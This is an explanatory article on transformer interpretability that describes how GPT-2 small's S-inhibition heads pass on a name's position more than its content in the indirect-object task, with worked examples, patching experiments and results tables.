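# Attention heads that attend to a token but pass on position or binding information instead of its content

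## Attention weights, values and the meanings of position

An attention head is the part of a transformer language model that carries information from one place in a text to another. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. For every word it handles, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that word and the words before it. These weights are easy to plot, but they don't show what information the head carries. A head with most of its weight on "John" may be passing on the word's position rather than the name.

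A head that attends to a token sometimes passes on the token's content, but it can also pass on other information. A well-known example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the computation and found four "S-inhibition heads" that act at the final "to" and put on average 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". These heads pass on both the name and the location of the first "John". The location has the larger effect, and the heads do not get it by attending to the first "John".

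### What a head reads and what it writes

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector. In GPT-2 the starting vector is the sum of one vector for the token and one for its index in the text. Every layer then reads the vectors and adds something to them. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, where whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it.

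Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ when it reaches a given head. Three matrices read from it. $W_Q$ turns the vector at the current position $i$ into a query $q_i$, $W_K$ turns the vector at each position $j \le i$ into a key $k_j$, and $W_V$ turns that same vector into a value. Queries and keys fix the attention weights (leaving out a constant scaling factor):

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

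The head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back into the residual stream. With $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ make up the QK circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to. $W_{OV}$ is the OV circuit, which determines what information the head moves. The weight $A_{ij}$ is a single number, so it scales the vector $W_{OV}\,x_j$ without changing what that vector contains. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, save every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. In the one-layer, attention-only models they use to introduce the idea, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

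The formula has $x_j$ in it, not the word at $j$, and most of the puzzle dissolves there. Written out,

$$x_j = \text{token vector} + \text{index vector} + \text{everything earlier layers wrote at } j$$

In an attention-only model, the last term is exactly the sum of the earlier heads' outputs, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains. GPT-2 also has feed-forward layers (MLPs), which add their own outputs. By the time the S-inhibition heads read the second "John", seven or eight layers have been able to write to that position, and some of what they wrote concerns other tokens. *InversionView* (2024), which presents a method for reading information out of activations, concludes that attention weights alone do not show whose information a head is routing, because in higher layers each position holds a mixture of information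 from across the context.

$W_{OV}$ also discards most of $x_j$. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head reads through a channel of 64, so the part of $x_j$ in the other 704 or more dimensions doesn't affect the head's output. Two heads with the same attention pattern can therefore pass on quite different information. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared several heads that all attend to the previous token. The two heads closest to the strongest one read from subspaces that overlapped with its subspace about as much as random ones would, and the others overlapped much less. The paper calls this weak evidence and suggests that dividing the work this way lets several heads together take more information from one token than a single head could.

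The attention pattern depends on the tokens, so it can carry information itself, and the split between where a head attends and what it moves is not completely clean. *InversionView* describes a first-layer head, in a model working with multi-digit numbers, whose output revealed a digit at a position the head was not attending to, because the lack of attention there was informative.

### A head with four dimensions

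In a toy example, the residual stream has four dimensions, the first two for word identity and the last two for a position label. "John" has the word code (1, 0), "Anna" has (−1, 0) and "Mary" has (0, 1). The head puts weight 0.9 on one token, which is initially "John" with label (1, 0), and weight 0.1 on "Mary" with label (0, 1). It therefore reads the vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1).

Take $W_{OV} = \mathrm{diag}(0,0,1,1)$, a matrix that erases the first two numbers and keeps the last two. The output is

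$$0.9\,(0,0,1,0) + 0.1\,(0,0,0,1) = (0,\,0,\,0.9,\,0.1)$$

The table sets this beside a head with the same attention weights and the opposite filter, $\mathrm{diag}(1,1,0,0)$.

| Token with weight 0.9 | Output of the label-passing head | Output of the word-copying head |
|---|---|---|
| "John", label (1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) |
| "Anna", label (1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1) | (−0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) |
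| "John", label (0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) |

The first head's output changes when the label changes but not when the word does. The two heads would look identical in a plot of attention weights.

The example holds the attention weights fixed. In a trained model, the keys are computed from the same $x_j$, so swapping "John" for "Anna" could change the 0.9 as well. Layer normalisation, which rescales $x_j$ before a head reads it, can also let through a little information about the word. Real heads need not line up with the axes, since they read directions that mix many coordinates and can write to different ones. The label need not describe the token that carries it either. For example, the pair (1, 0) stored at the second "John" could record where the first "John" is.

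### A measured case: walks on a grid

Researchers can rarely check how cleanly a real head's values split into word and position, but they could in one recent small model. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained transformers to predict the next move of a random walker that steps left, right, up or down. In the simplest variant, the walker must be back at its starting point after 20 steps. Each token is a move, and the model receives at most eight of them.

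The version the paper dissects has one layer and one head, and its attention is almost flat: after $t$ moves, each gets a weight of about $1/t$. For a move $c$ at index $i$, the vector the head would write is

$$w(c, i) \approx b + a_c + p_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, $a_c$ depends only on the move and $p_i$ only on the index. Imagine a table with a row for each move and a column for each index; every entry is then a row effect plus a column effect. What remains, the part that depends on a particular pairing of move and index, accounts for less than $2 \times 10^{-5}$ of the variance, or under one part in fifty thousand. Layer normalisation could have tangled the two codes together, and in this model it hardly does.

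Averaging over the walk then gives the head both a location and a time. The codes for opposite moves lie opposite each other in a plane, so their average tracks the walker's net displacement divided by $t$. The average of the index codes is the same for every walk of length $t$, so it encodes the elapsed time, roughly as $\log t$. The flat attention pattern doesn't show that the head is computing either quantity.

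The variance figure comes from a single trained model, though the same additive pattern appeared across the study's walk variants and model sizes. The case is also easier than the one in GPT-2 small. This head passes on both codes, whereas the toy head filtered one out. There are no earlier heads to supply it with information, and "position" means the index of the token it reads.

### Four things "position" can mean

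In the GPT-2 sentence, "position" has at least four senses. Counting tokens from "When" as 1, the first "John" has *absolute index* 4. Its *distance* from the second "John", at index 10, is 6. It is second in *order* among the names. The fourth sense is *duplication status*, or whether a name has occurred before, as it has for the second "John". A head can transmit this yes-or-no property without transmitting where the earlier occurrence was.

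Small edits to the sentence pull some of these apart.

| Edit | Index of the first "John" | Distance back to it from the second clause's name | Its order among the names | Is the second clause's name a repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | second | yes |
| Five tokens added at the front | 9 | 6 | second | yes |
| Two adjectives added before "store" | 4 | 8 | second | yes |
| First "Mary" and first "John" trade places | 2 | 8 | first | yes |
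| "Mary" becomes "she" | 4 | 6 | first | yes |
| Second "John" becomes "Charlie" | 4 | 6 | second | no |

Swapping the two names is an obvious test for a position signal, but it changes absolute index, distance and order at once. If a head's effect reverses after the swap, the head passes on position in some sense, but we can't tell which from this edit alone. Wang and colleagues also tried longer openings, which had almost no effect on the S-inhibition heads' contribution. This counts against absolute index as the signal. They expected the signal to be mostly about distance, but a longer opening would preserve order just as well. Replacing "Mary" with "she" changes only order among the three, but it removes the only name that could receive the drink.

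GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream at the start, so a head's values can in principle contain the token's index directly. Many later models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the index but leave the values unchanged. In those models, a value can contain position information only if an earlier component has written it into the stream. Larger models also attach labels to entities and their attributes, which later papers call binding IDs and ordering IDs. An ordering ID depends on the order in which entities are introduced, regardless of how many tokens separate them.

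### How heads combine

When a head passes on a label for some other token, an earlier component must have written that label at a position the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, or ways a later head can use an earlier head's output. In query composition, the earlier output is at the later head's current position and changes its query. In key composition, it is at a position the later head might attend to and changes the key there. In value composition, it becomes part of the information the later head moves to its current position.

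Query and key composition change the attention pattern. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, use key composition. Suppose a text contains A B and later A again. One head copies information about A onto the position of B. When the second A arrives, the induction head's query matches the key at B because that key now records that A came just before. The head therefore attends to B and can predict that B comes next.

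Value composition leaves the pattern alone and changes the cargo. Put the first head's output into the second head's formula and the sum becomes

$$\sum_{k} \big(A^{(2)} A^{(1)}\big)_{ik}\; W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_k$$

Two heads in sequence behave like one "virtual" head that moves information from $k$ to $i$ through an intermediate position $j$. The second head's attention pattern shows $j$, where it collected the information, but not the origin $k$. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads mattered little in their small two-layer models. They matter a good deal more in GPT-2 small, where the S-inhibition heads use value composition to get the location of the first "John" from earlier heads that wrote it at the second "John".

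### Intervening on a running model

The rest of the model may not use everything a head could read. Most of the evidence about what it does use comes from experiments that alter a model partway through its computation.

The basic experiment is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on a second prompt while replacing one activation with the saved one, and looks at how the output changes. For example, if the first prompt is "The Louvre is in" and the second is "The Colosseum is in", a patch that shifts the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris" has replaced an activation that carries information related to the landmark. The method detects only components that handle differences between the prompts, so it misses those that handle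 the language or the fact that the answer is a place, which both prompts share.

Patching activations from a working ("clean") prompt into an altered ("corrupted") one tests which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the reverse direction tests which are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, but corrupting A alone breaks the output. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone recovers the output, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B is still intact.

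What an experiment shows about the information a head sends depends almost entirely on the pair of prompts it compares. For example, the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" should be completed with "Mary", the second name. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt this prompt. Changing the later "John" to "Mary" makes the answer "John", the first name, so both the word and its position change. If the opening names are also swapped ("Mary and John", then "Mary"), the answer is still "John" but is now the second name, so only the word differs from the original. A component that responds to the first corruption but not to the second is a good candidate for carrying position.

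Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of the patch. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced under that name, limits the change to the route from one sender to one receiver. They first run the model on both prompts and save the activations. Next they rerun the original prompt with every attention head frozen at its original output, except the sender, which takes its output from the other prompt, and they record the receiver's resulting input. Finally, they run the original prompt again and replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one. The receiver can be a single head's query, key or value, so the technique can distinguish the three kinds of composition. The route is only loosely "direct", because the signal may still pass through MLPs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that later work generalised the idea to any number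 of paths.

Mean ablation removes a component's specific contribution by replacing its output with an average over a reference set of texts. Wang and colleagues preferred this to substituting zeros, which gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the average value. The reference set determines which information the ablation removes. Theirs used the task's sentence templates with three unrelated names, as in "Mary and John" followed by "Charlie". A name always repeats in the task's ordinary sentences, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name was duplicated, which was one of the signals under study.

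These experiments are usually scored by the logit difference. A model gives every possible next token a number, its logit, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those numbers. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures how strongly the model favours the right name over the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model gave the right name only 49% probability on average, because other continuations were also possible. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the measure partly because it also detects components that make the right answer less likely. However, it misses changes that raise or lower both names' logits equally. A patch that makes the model predict "the" instead of a name can change the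 text substantially but barely change the logit difference.

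## S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues built their study around sentences with the same structure as the one about Mary and John. The opening clause introduces two people, the main clause names one of them again as the giver, and the text stops just before the receiver's name. The receiver is the indirect object of "gave", so Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification.

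IO is the position of the indirect object, "Mary", which appears once in the sentence. S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject, "John". S1+1 is the token just after S1, here "went". END is the final "to", where the model has to predict the next word.

The test sentences came from 15 templates, filled in with names from a list of 100 English first names. Every name, place and object was a single token, so that matching words would line up across sentences. Each template had two versions, with the subject's name either first or second in the opening clause. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object higher than the subject 99.3% of the time.

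### The heads involved

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does something close to this, mostly with 26 of its 144 heads, which they sort into seven classes. (They count 28 heads in the abstract on the ICLR conference site.) Head 7.3 is head 3 of layer 7, and layers and heads are both numbered from zero.

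| Class | Heads | Attention | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | from S1+1 to S1 | copy information about S1 one token forward |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0, more loosely 0.10 | from S2 to S1 | record at S2 that the name is a repeat, and where S1 is |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9, more loosely 5.8, 5.9 | from S2 to S1+1 | the same, by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from END to S2 | lower the name movers' attention to S1 |
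| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from END to IO | copy the attended name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | from END to IO | lower the score of the attended name |
| Backup name mover heads | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | from END, mostly to the names | take over if the name movers fail |

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which concerns automated systems that do this kind of research, still groups the heads by these roles.

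At S2, the duplicate-token and induction heads write information about the earlier "John". The S-inhibition heads move this information from S2 to the residual stream at END. The name movers then form their queries from that stream, attend to "Mary" more than to "John", and copy "Mary" to the output. The S-inhibition heads therefore influence the answer without having to attend to "Mary".

### Working back from the answer

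Wang and colleagues found the heads in reverse order, starting with those that affect the logits directly. They path patched each head's output at END along its direct path to the logits, replacing it with the head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names, none repeated. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on IO.

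To check that the name mover heads copy what they attend to, the researchers took the residual stream at each name just after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head had attended only to that name. They then converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The token a name mover attends to is therefore a good guide to the content it passes on.

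The name movers' attention to "Mary" depends on their queries and keys. Wang and colleagues focused on the query at END because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so the key at its position probably holds little information specific to the task. They path patched every earlier head into the name movers' queries, again with outputs from the three-name sentences, and four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) caused a significant drop. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to IO. The four heads therefore normally reduce attention to S1, hence the name "S-inhibition".

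The four S-inhibition heads differ in strength. Wang and colleagues ran a cut-down model in which only the 26 heads worked normally and every other head was mean-ablated. Its logit difference was about 3.10, which fell to 0.24 when the four were ablated too. Restoring one of the four at a time raised it to 1.01 for head 8.10, 0.92 for 7.9, 0.86 for 8.6 and 0.43 for 7.3.

These heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2. Part of their effect comes from copying the name "John" to END, which makes the name movers attend less to any "John". Someone who saw only the attention plot would probably guess this mechanism. To measure how much of the effect it explains, Wang and colleagues needed sentences in which the name and its position pointed to different answers.

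### Six donor sentences

The researchers used ordinary activation patching, replacing the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads in a run on the original sentence with their outputs on a donor sentence. Path patching would have been poorly suited because the later heads in the circuit depend on one another. For example, knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated.

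Three edits produced the donors. The first replaces both names with random ones and keeps the positions the same. The second swaps IO with S1, so the sentence begins "When John and Mary" and John is still the giver. The repeated name is unchanged, but its first mention has moved. The third makes IO the giver: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The repeated name is now "Mary" instead of "John", and its first mention comes first instead of second, so this edit reverses both kinds of information.

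Combining the edits gives six donors. The table shows them for the Mary and John sentence, with "Anna" and "Tom" as the random names. The score is always the logit of the original IO ("Mary") minus that of the original S ("John"), averaged over the dataset.

| Donor's opening names, then its giver | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, then John | original | original | 3.55 |
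| Anna and Tom, then Tom | original | random | 2.45 |
| John and Mary, then Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 |
| John and Mary, then John | inverted | original | −0.99 |
| Tom and Anna, then Tom | inverted | random | −1.96 |
| Mary and John, then Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

The donor "John and Mary, then John" is the clearest test. Its giver is John, as in the original sentence, so the S-inhibition heads attend to the same word and any name they send is the correct one. The average score is −0.99, which favours "John" by odds of about 2.7 to 1, whereas the model would still answer "Mary" if only the name mattered. The only relevant change is the position of the first "John" in the donor.

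In the converse case, "John and Mary, then Mary", the heads' output carries the wrong name but the right position, and the model still favours "Mary", with a score of 1.77. With random names, which give no useful information about the names in the original sentence, changing only the position signal moves the score from 2.45 to −1.96.

Word identity still affects the score. Inverting the name signal lowers it by 1.78 when the position signal is original and by 2.17 when the position signal is inverted. With both signals inverted, the score is −3.16, close to the baseline with its sign reversed, and the name movers attend to S1 and copy it. Wang and colleagues report that the two signals together account for the whole average gap between the name movers' attention to IO and to S1.

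### Checking the formula

They summarise the results with a simple sum. Let $S_{pos}$ be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. Let $S_{tok}$ be 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the inverted one. Then

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

The formula can be checked against each donor. In the table, a miss is the measured score minus the predicted one.

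| Position signal, token signal | Measured | Formula | Miss | Miss with 0.28 added to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original, original | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| original, random | 2.45 | 2.31 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| original, inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| inverted, original | −0.99 | −1.32 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| inverted, random | −1.96 | −2.31 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| inverted, inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

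The formula is too low for all six donors, by an average of 0.28, or just under 8% of the baseline (Wang and colleagues give 7%). Adding a constant of 0.28 reduces the average size of the error to 0.10, less than 3% of the baseline. Because the six donors form a balanced design, the best constant is the mean of the six scores, and the best coefficients are 2.31 and 0.99 with or without it.

The constant represents a small push towards "Mary" regardless of what the S-inhibition heads output, as expected given that the rest of the model is still processing the original sentence. Leaving it out does not change the main result. The formula attributes about 70% of the total swing between the baseline and the fully inverted donor to position and 30% to the name. The additive form holds up reasonably well, since reversing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.54 with the original name, 4.41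 with a random name and 4.93 with the inverted name.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeated the experiment on new sentences without the random-name donors. Their fit was

$$0.048 + 2.005\,S_{pos} + 0.768\,S_{tok}$$

Position again has well over twice the weight of the name. The constant is much smaller, and the missing donors don't explain the difference, because the original table's constant would be about 0.29 without its two random-name rows. The constant therefore seems to depend on the particular sentences, while the ratio between the two signals is more stable.

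Mueller and colleagues describe one of the edits as inverting the subject's name while keeping its position, but in the original construction, making IO the giver changes both. The difference seems to be in the description, not the data. If they had labelled the donors as their text describes, the original scores would give a position coefficient close to zero, far from the 2.005 they found.

They also tested whether different heads carry different signals. They patched each possible subset of the four heads to try to change one signal at a time, and measured how far the result fell from their formula's prediction. For position, the best subset was 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, with a mean squared error of 2.45. For the name, they chose head 8.10, with an error of 2.82, although 7.9 had nearly the same error, 2.80. An error of 2.45 means a typical miss of about 1.6 logits, which is large for scores that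 run from roughly −3 to 3. Some of that is ordinary variation between sentences, since the formula predicts the same score for every sentence with a given pair of signals. At best, individual heads tend to carry one signal more than the other, and the results came closer to the formula's predictions when they looked for each signal in particular directions inside the heads' outputs.

### Absolute index, distance or order

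A logit difference that reverses when the two opening names trade places could depend on absolute index, distance or order. Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with extra words at the front, and the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. If the heads passed on absolute index, and the first "John" was at index 4 in the original sentence but index 9 in the donor, the patched signal would point to the wrong place and the logit difference should change. Because it barely did, distance and order remain as explanations.

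Wang and colleagues favoured distance, partly because earlier work on induction heads had found models doing this kind of pointer arithmetic, but they said they had no complete answer. Later papers usually describe the finding in terms of order. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarises the dominant part of the signal as an instruction about the name in first or second position, and *Talking Heads* (2024) reports components of the heads' weights that inhibit one position or the other. The distance and order readings both fit all six donors.

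Duplication status is also absent from the table because the giver's name is repeated in all six donors. A signal meaning "this name has occurred before" would be identical in all of them, so the experiment can't show whether the S-inhibition heads send it.

### Where the location comes from

To find which heads store the location of S1 at S2, Wang and colleagues path patched earlier heads, at the S2 position, into the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values. Patching into the values had the largest effect, as value composition predicts, and patching into the queries had no significant direct effect. Four earlier heads stood out: 0.1 and 3.0, which attend from S2 to S1, and 5.5 and 6.9, which attend from S2 to S1+1.

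The proposed roles were also tested outside the task, on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A head that detects repeats should attend from each token in the copy to its first occurrence, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that did this most. An induction head should attend to the token after the first occurrence, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five on that measure. Both were also among the 20 heads that most raised the score of the token that came next in the sequence. The two heads that attended most to the previous token were 4.11 and 2.2, the same two that path patching had identified as feeding the induction heads' keys.

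The next experiment applied the idea behind the six donors one stage earlier. The researchers patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with their outputs from sentences with altered positions. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they instead changed the names at S1 and S2 and kept the positions, it fell less than 8% as much.

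So nearly all of the position signal passes through these earlier heads, but hardly any of the name signal does. An S-inhibition head can get the name from S2 itself. S2 is a "John" token, so its residual stream has contained the vector for "John" since the start of the computation. By attending to S2, the head can read both this name and the location of a different token, which earlier heads wrote there. Wang and colleagues did not test this account of the name signal directly, but it fits the two percentages.

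Both groups of earlier heads seem necessary. Ablating the three duplicate-token heads in the cut-down model reduced its logit difference from 3.10 to 0.60. Ablating the four induction heads reduced it to 0.97, and ablating the two previous-token heads reduced it to 1.31. If either group could fully substitute for the other, losing one would have had little effect.

Head 0.1 is in the first layer, where the residual stream at S1 holds only the vector for "John" and the vector for S1's index. S2 already has the vector for "John", so the only information about S1 that the head can add is its index. This makes the result with longer openings more puzzling, because the signal from the S-inhibition heads hardly changes when all the indices shift together. A component between head 0.1 and the S-inhibition heads may compare S1's index with S2's, and several MLP layers could do this. Wang and colleagues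 did not investigate how absolute position might be converted into relative position.

### Why an induction head can act as a pointer

An induction head normally predicts B when A reappears after an earlier A B. By this rule, the head should predict "went" at the second "John" in the example, because "went" followed the first. That prediction doesn't help identify who receives the drink, and GPT-2 small doesn't need to produce "went" at the end of the sentence.

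The head finds "went" by locating the earlier "John", so where it attends depends on the position of S1. It can copy the index of the token at S1+1, which is one more than the index of S1, and it may also copy whatever the previous-token heads moved there from S1. Once the head has written this at S2, a later head can use it as a reference to S1 without using the word "went". Wang and colleagues describe the output as both a pointer to S1 and a sign that the name is a repeat, and they list it as an example of heads sharing the location of information instead of copying the information.

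| Step | Ordinary induction | In the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A previous-token head writes information about A at the next token | information about A at B | information about "John" at "went" |
| The induction head matches the repeated A | attends from A to B | attends from S2 to S1+1 |
| The output that later heads use | the identity of B | where S1 is, and that "John" has occurred before |

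The name-order swap that defines the position signal also changes the word after the first "John" (S1+1), which is "went" in "When Mary and John went" and "and" in "When John and Mary went". An induction head that copied only the identity of S1+1 would therefore send different words in the two orders, and a later head could in principle infer the order from them. The tests with random names and longer openings don't rule this out, because they leave S1+1 unchanged. This possibility applies only to the induction heads, because the duplicate-token heads attend to S1 itself, which is "John" in either order. A donor that changed the order but kept the same word after both names would show whether this happens.

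Wang and colleagues state that they did not work out how the induction heads' outputs come to serve as position signals. The behavioural evidence is reasonably strong because patching these heads' outputs removes the effect, but what those outputs contain is still inferred from the pattern of results.

### What the study leaves open

Nearly all of this evidence comes from activations and attention patterns, with little from the weights. Wang and colleagues wanted to check that the duplicate-token heads' QK matrix detects matching tokens and that their OV matrix copies index vectors. They also wanted to verify the induction heads' copying and key composition in the weights, but did not have time for any of these checks.

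*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) measured how strongly the output of each earlier head overlaps with the directions an induction head's QK matrix reads. Head 4.11 ranked first among 60 earlier heads for induction head 5.5 and first among 72 for induction head 6.9. This supports the proposed connection between previous-token and induction heads, although overlap between weights can't show that the model relies on it in a particular sentence.

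*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks weight matrices into smaller components and studies what each one does. In head 3.0, a component that responds to "John" and another that writes a "duplicate name" signal have a strong causal effect on each other. The paper describes writing that signal as the head's main role. If that is right, S1's location would have to come mainly from head 0.1 and the induction heads. The patching experiments are compatible with this split because they treated all of these heads as one group. In head 4.11, the paper finds components that write a signal meaning roughly "follows a name", which the proposed route also needs.

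Wang and colleagues also say they do not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Path patching into the heads' keys at S2 gave a partial clue. Through the keys, heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 all helped the model, while 0.1 and 3.0, which help through the values, hurt it. The three helpful heads, which Wang and colleagues call "fuzzy", have imprecise attention patterns. Head 0.10 spreads some of its attention over the words between S1 and S2, and 5.8 puts less than 0.1 on S1+1. Wang and colleagues suggest that these three heads amplify the position signal, perhaps by making S2 easier for the S-inhibition heads to attend to.

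The average of 0.51 also means that nearly half of these heads' attention goes to tokens other than S2. Some of that attention may contribute little. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), which uses the singular vectors of these same heads' weights to trace signals between them, notes that heads normally attend to the first token when they have nothing to add at a given position. But Wang and colleagues do not report where the rest of the S-inhibition heads' attention goes, and the patched outputs contain whatever the heads collected from every token.

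"Interpretability in the Wild" barely studies the MLPs. The model can't do the task without them, since knocking out all of them except the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1, although knocking out any single MLP after the first had little effect. MLPs are also the most likely place for an absolute index to become a distance or an order, so studying them would help determine what the position signal contains.

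The 26 heads alone achieve 87% of the full model's logit difference, but this is weak evidence that the list of heads is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came even closer, within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two scores. If the circuit contained every head that matters, the scores should fall by similar amounts.

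The circuit and the full model behaved similarly when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed from both. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between them, 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. One of these sets was 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, a mixture of previous-token, induction and name mover heads. Because the sets cut across the classes, it is hard to say what the circuit is missing. Other heads evidently do some of the same work. When both names occur twice, a case the circuit was not built to explain, the model prefers the wrong name in 23% of sentences.

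The six-donor result doesn't depend on the list of 26 heads being complete, because the full model ran throughout and only the outputs of four heads changed. The upstream account depends more on the list. The 88% figure measures how much of the effect passes through the duplicate-token and induction heads, but the cut-down model's scores might differ if heads outside the list could compensate.

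## The position signal as a direction in activation space

Patching the whole output of the four S-inhibition heads shows that it contains both a position signal and a name signal, but not how the 768 numbers at END encode them. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda reasoned that a single number could encode the position signal, because the signal has only two values, avoid the first name or avoid the second. They found such a number, and also a second candidate that passed the same patching test in a part of the model that seems to play no role in the task.

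The sentences come in two orders. In an ABB sentence the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John", then "John gave"), and in a BAB sentence the subject comes first ("John and Mary", then "John gave").

### Patching a single number

For a vector $v$ of length 1 with as many entries as the activation $h$, the dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $v$. If $v$ carries the position signal, this number should fall in one range for ABB sentences and in another for BAB sentences, whatever the names are. A subspace extends this idea to several perpendicular directions.

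Subspace patching overwrites only this number. With $h_A$ from the donor sentence and $h_B$ from the sentence the model is processing, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was.

Makelov and colleagues looked for $v$ in the residual stream at END just after layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. One of their two methods starts from the name movers' attention. Attention scores depend almost linearly on the residual stream, so they could compute the direction that most efficiently shifts attention from one name to the other. They averaged this direction over many sentences and the three name movers.

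The other method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses only the model's answers. It patches activations along a candidate direction from one sentence, the donor, into another, and adjusts the direction until the model answers as if the second sentence had the donor's name order. The direction was trained on several hundred sentence pairs from two templates, then tested on a third template with new names, objects and places.

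The test pairs had the same names in opposite orders, so a successful patch should make the model prefer "John". The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. A fall of 100% removes the preference for "Mary", and a larger fall reverses it.

| What they patched at END | Fall in logit difference | Runs in which the model answered with the subject's name |
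|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction computed from the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Whole hidden activation of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |

Patching a single direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole stream, so the rest of the donor's activation must have worked slightly against the change. The size of the effect is also close to that in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where reversing only the position signal lowered the logit difference by about 128%. Changing the activation along one direction of the 768-dimensional stream seems to be enough to produce the whole position effect.

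The two residual-stream directions are also similar to each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with roughly 0.03 for random vectors of this size. The trained direction has 91% of its length in the 192 dimensions that the three name movers' queries read, while a random vector would have about half. Patching only the component in those dimensions still lowered the logit difference by 127.5%. Among all the heads and MLPs, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the trained direction in ABB and BAB sentences.

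The direction encodes which of two name orders the sentence has. Because the test again swaps the two names, these results don't show which sense of position the number encodes.

### How a patch can succeed through a dormant route

In the last two rows of the table, replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model give the right answer, but replacing one number inside it removed nearly half of the model's preference. Makelov and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction with a network small enough to work through by hand.

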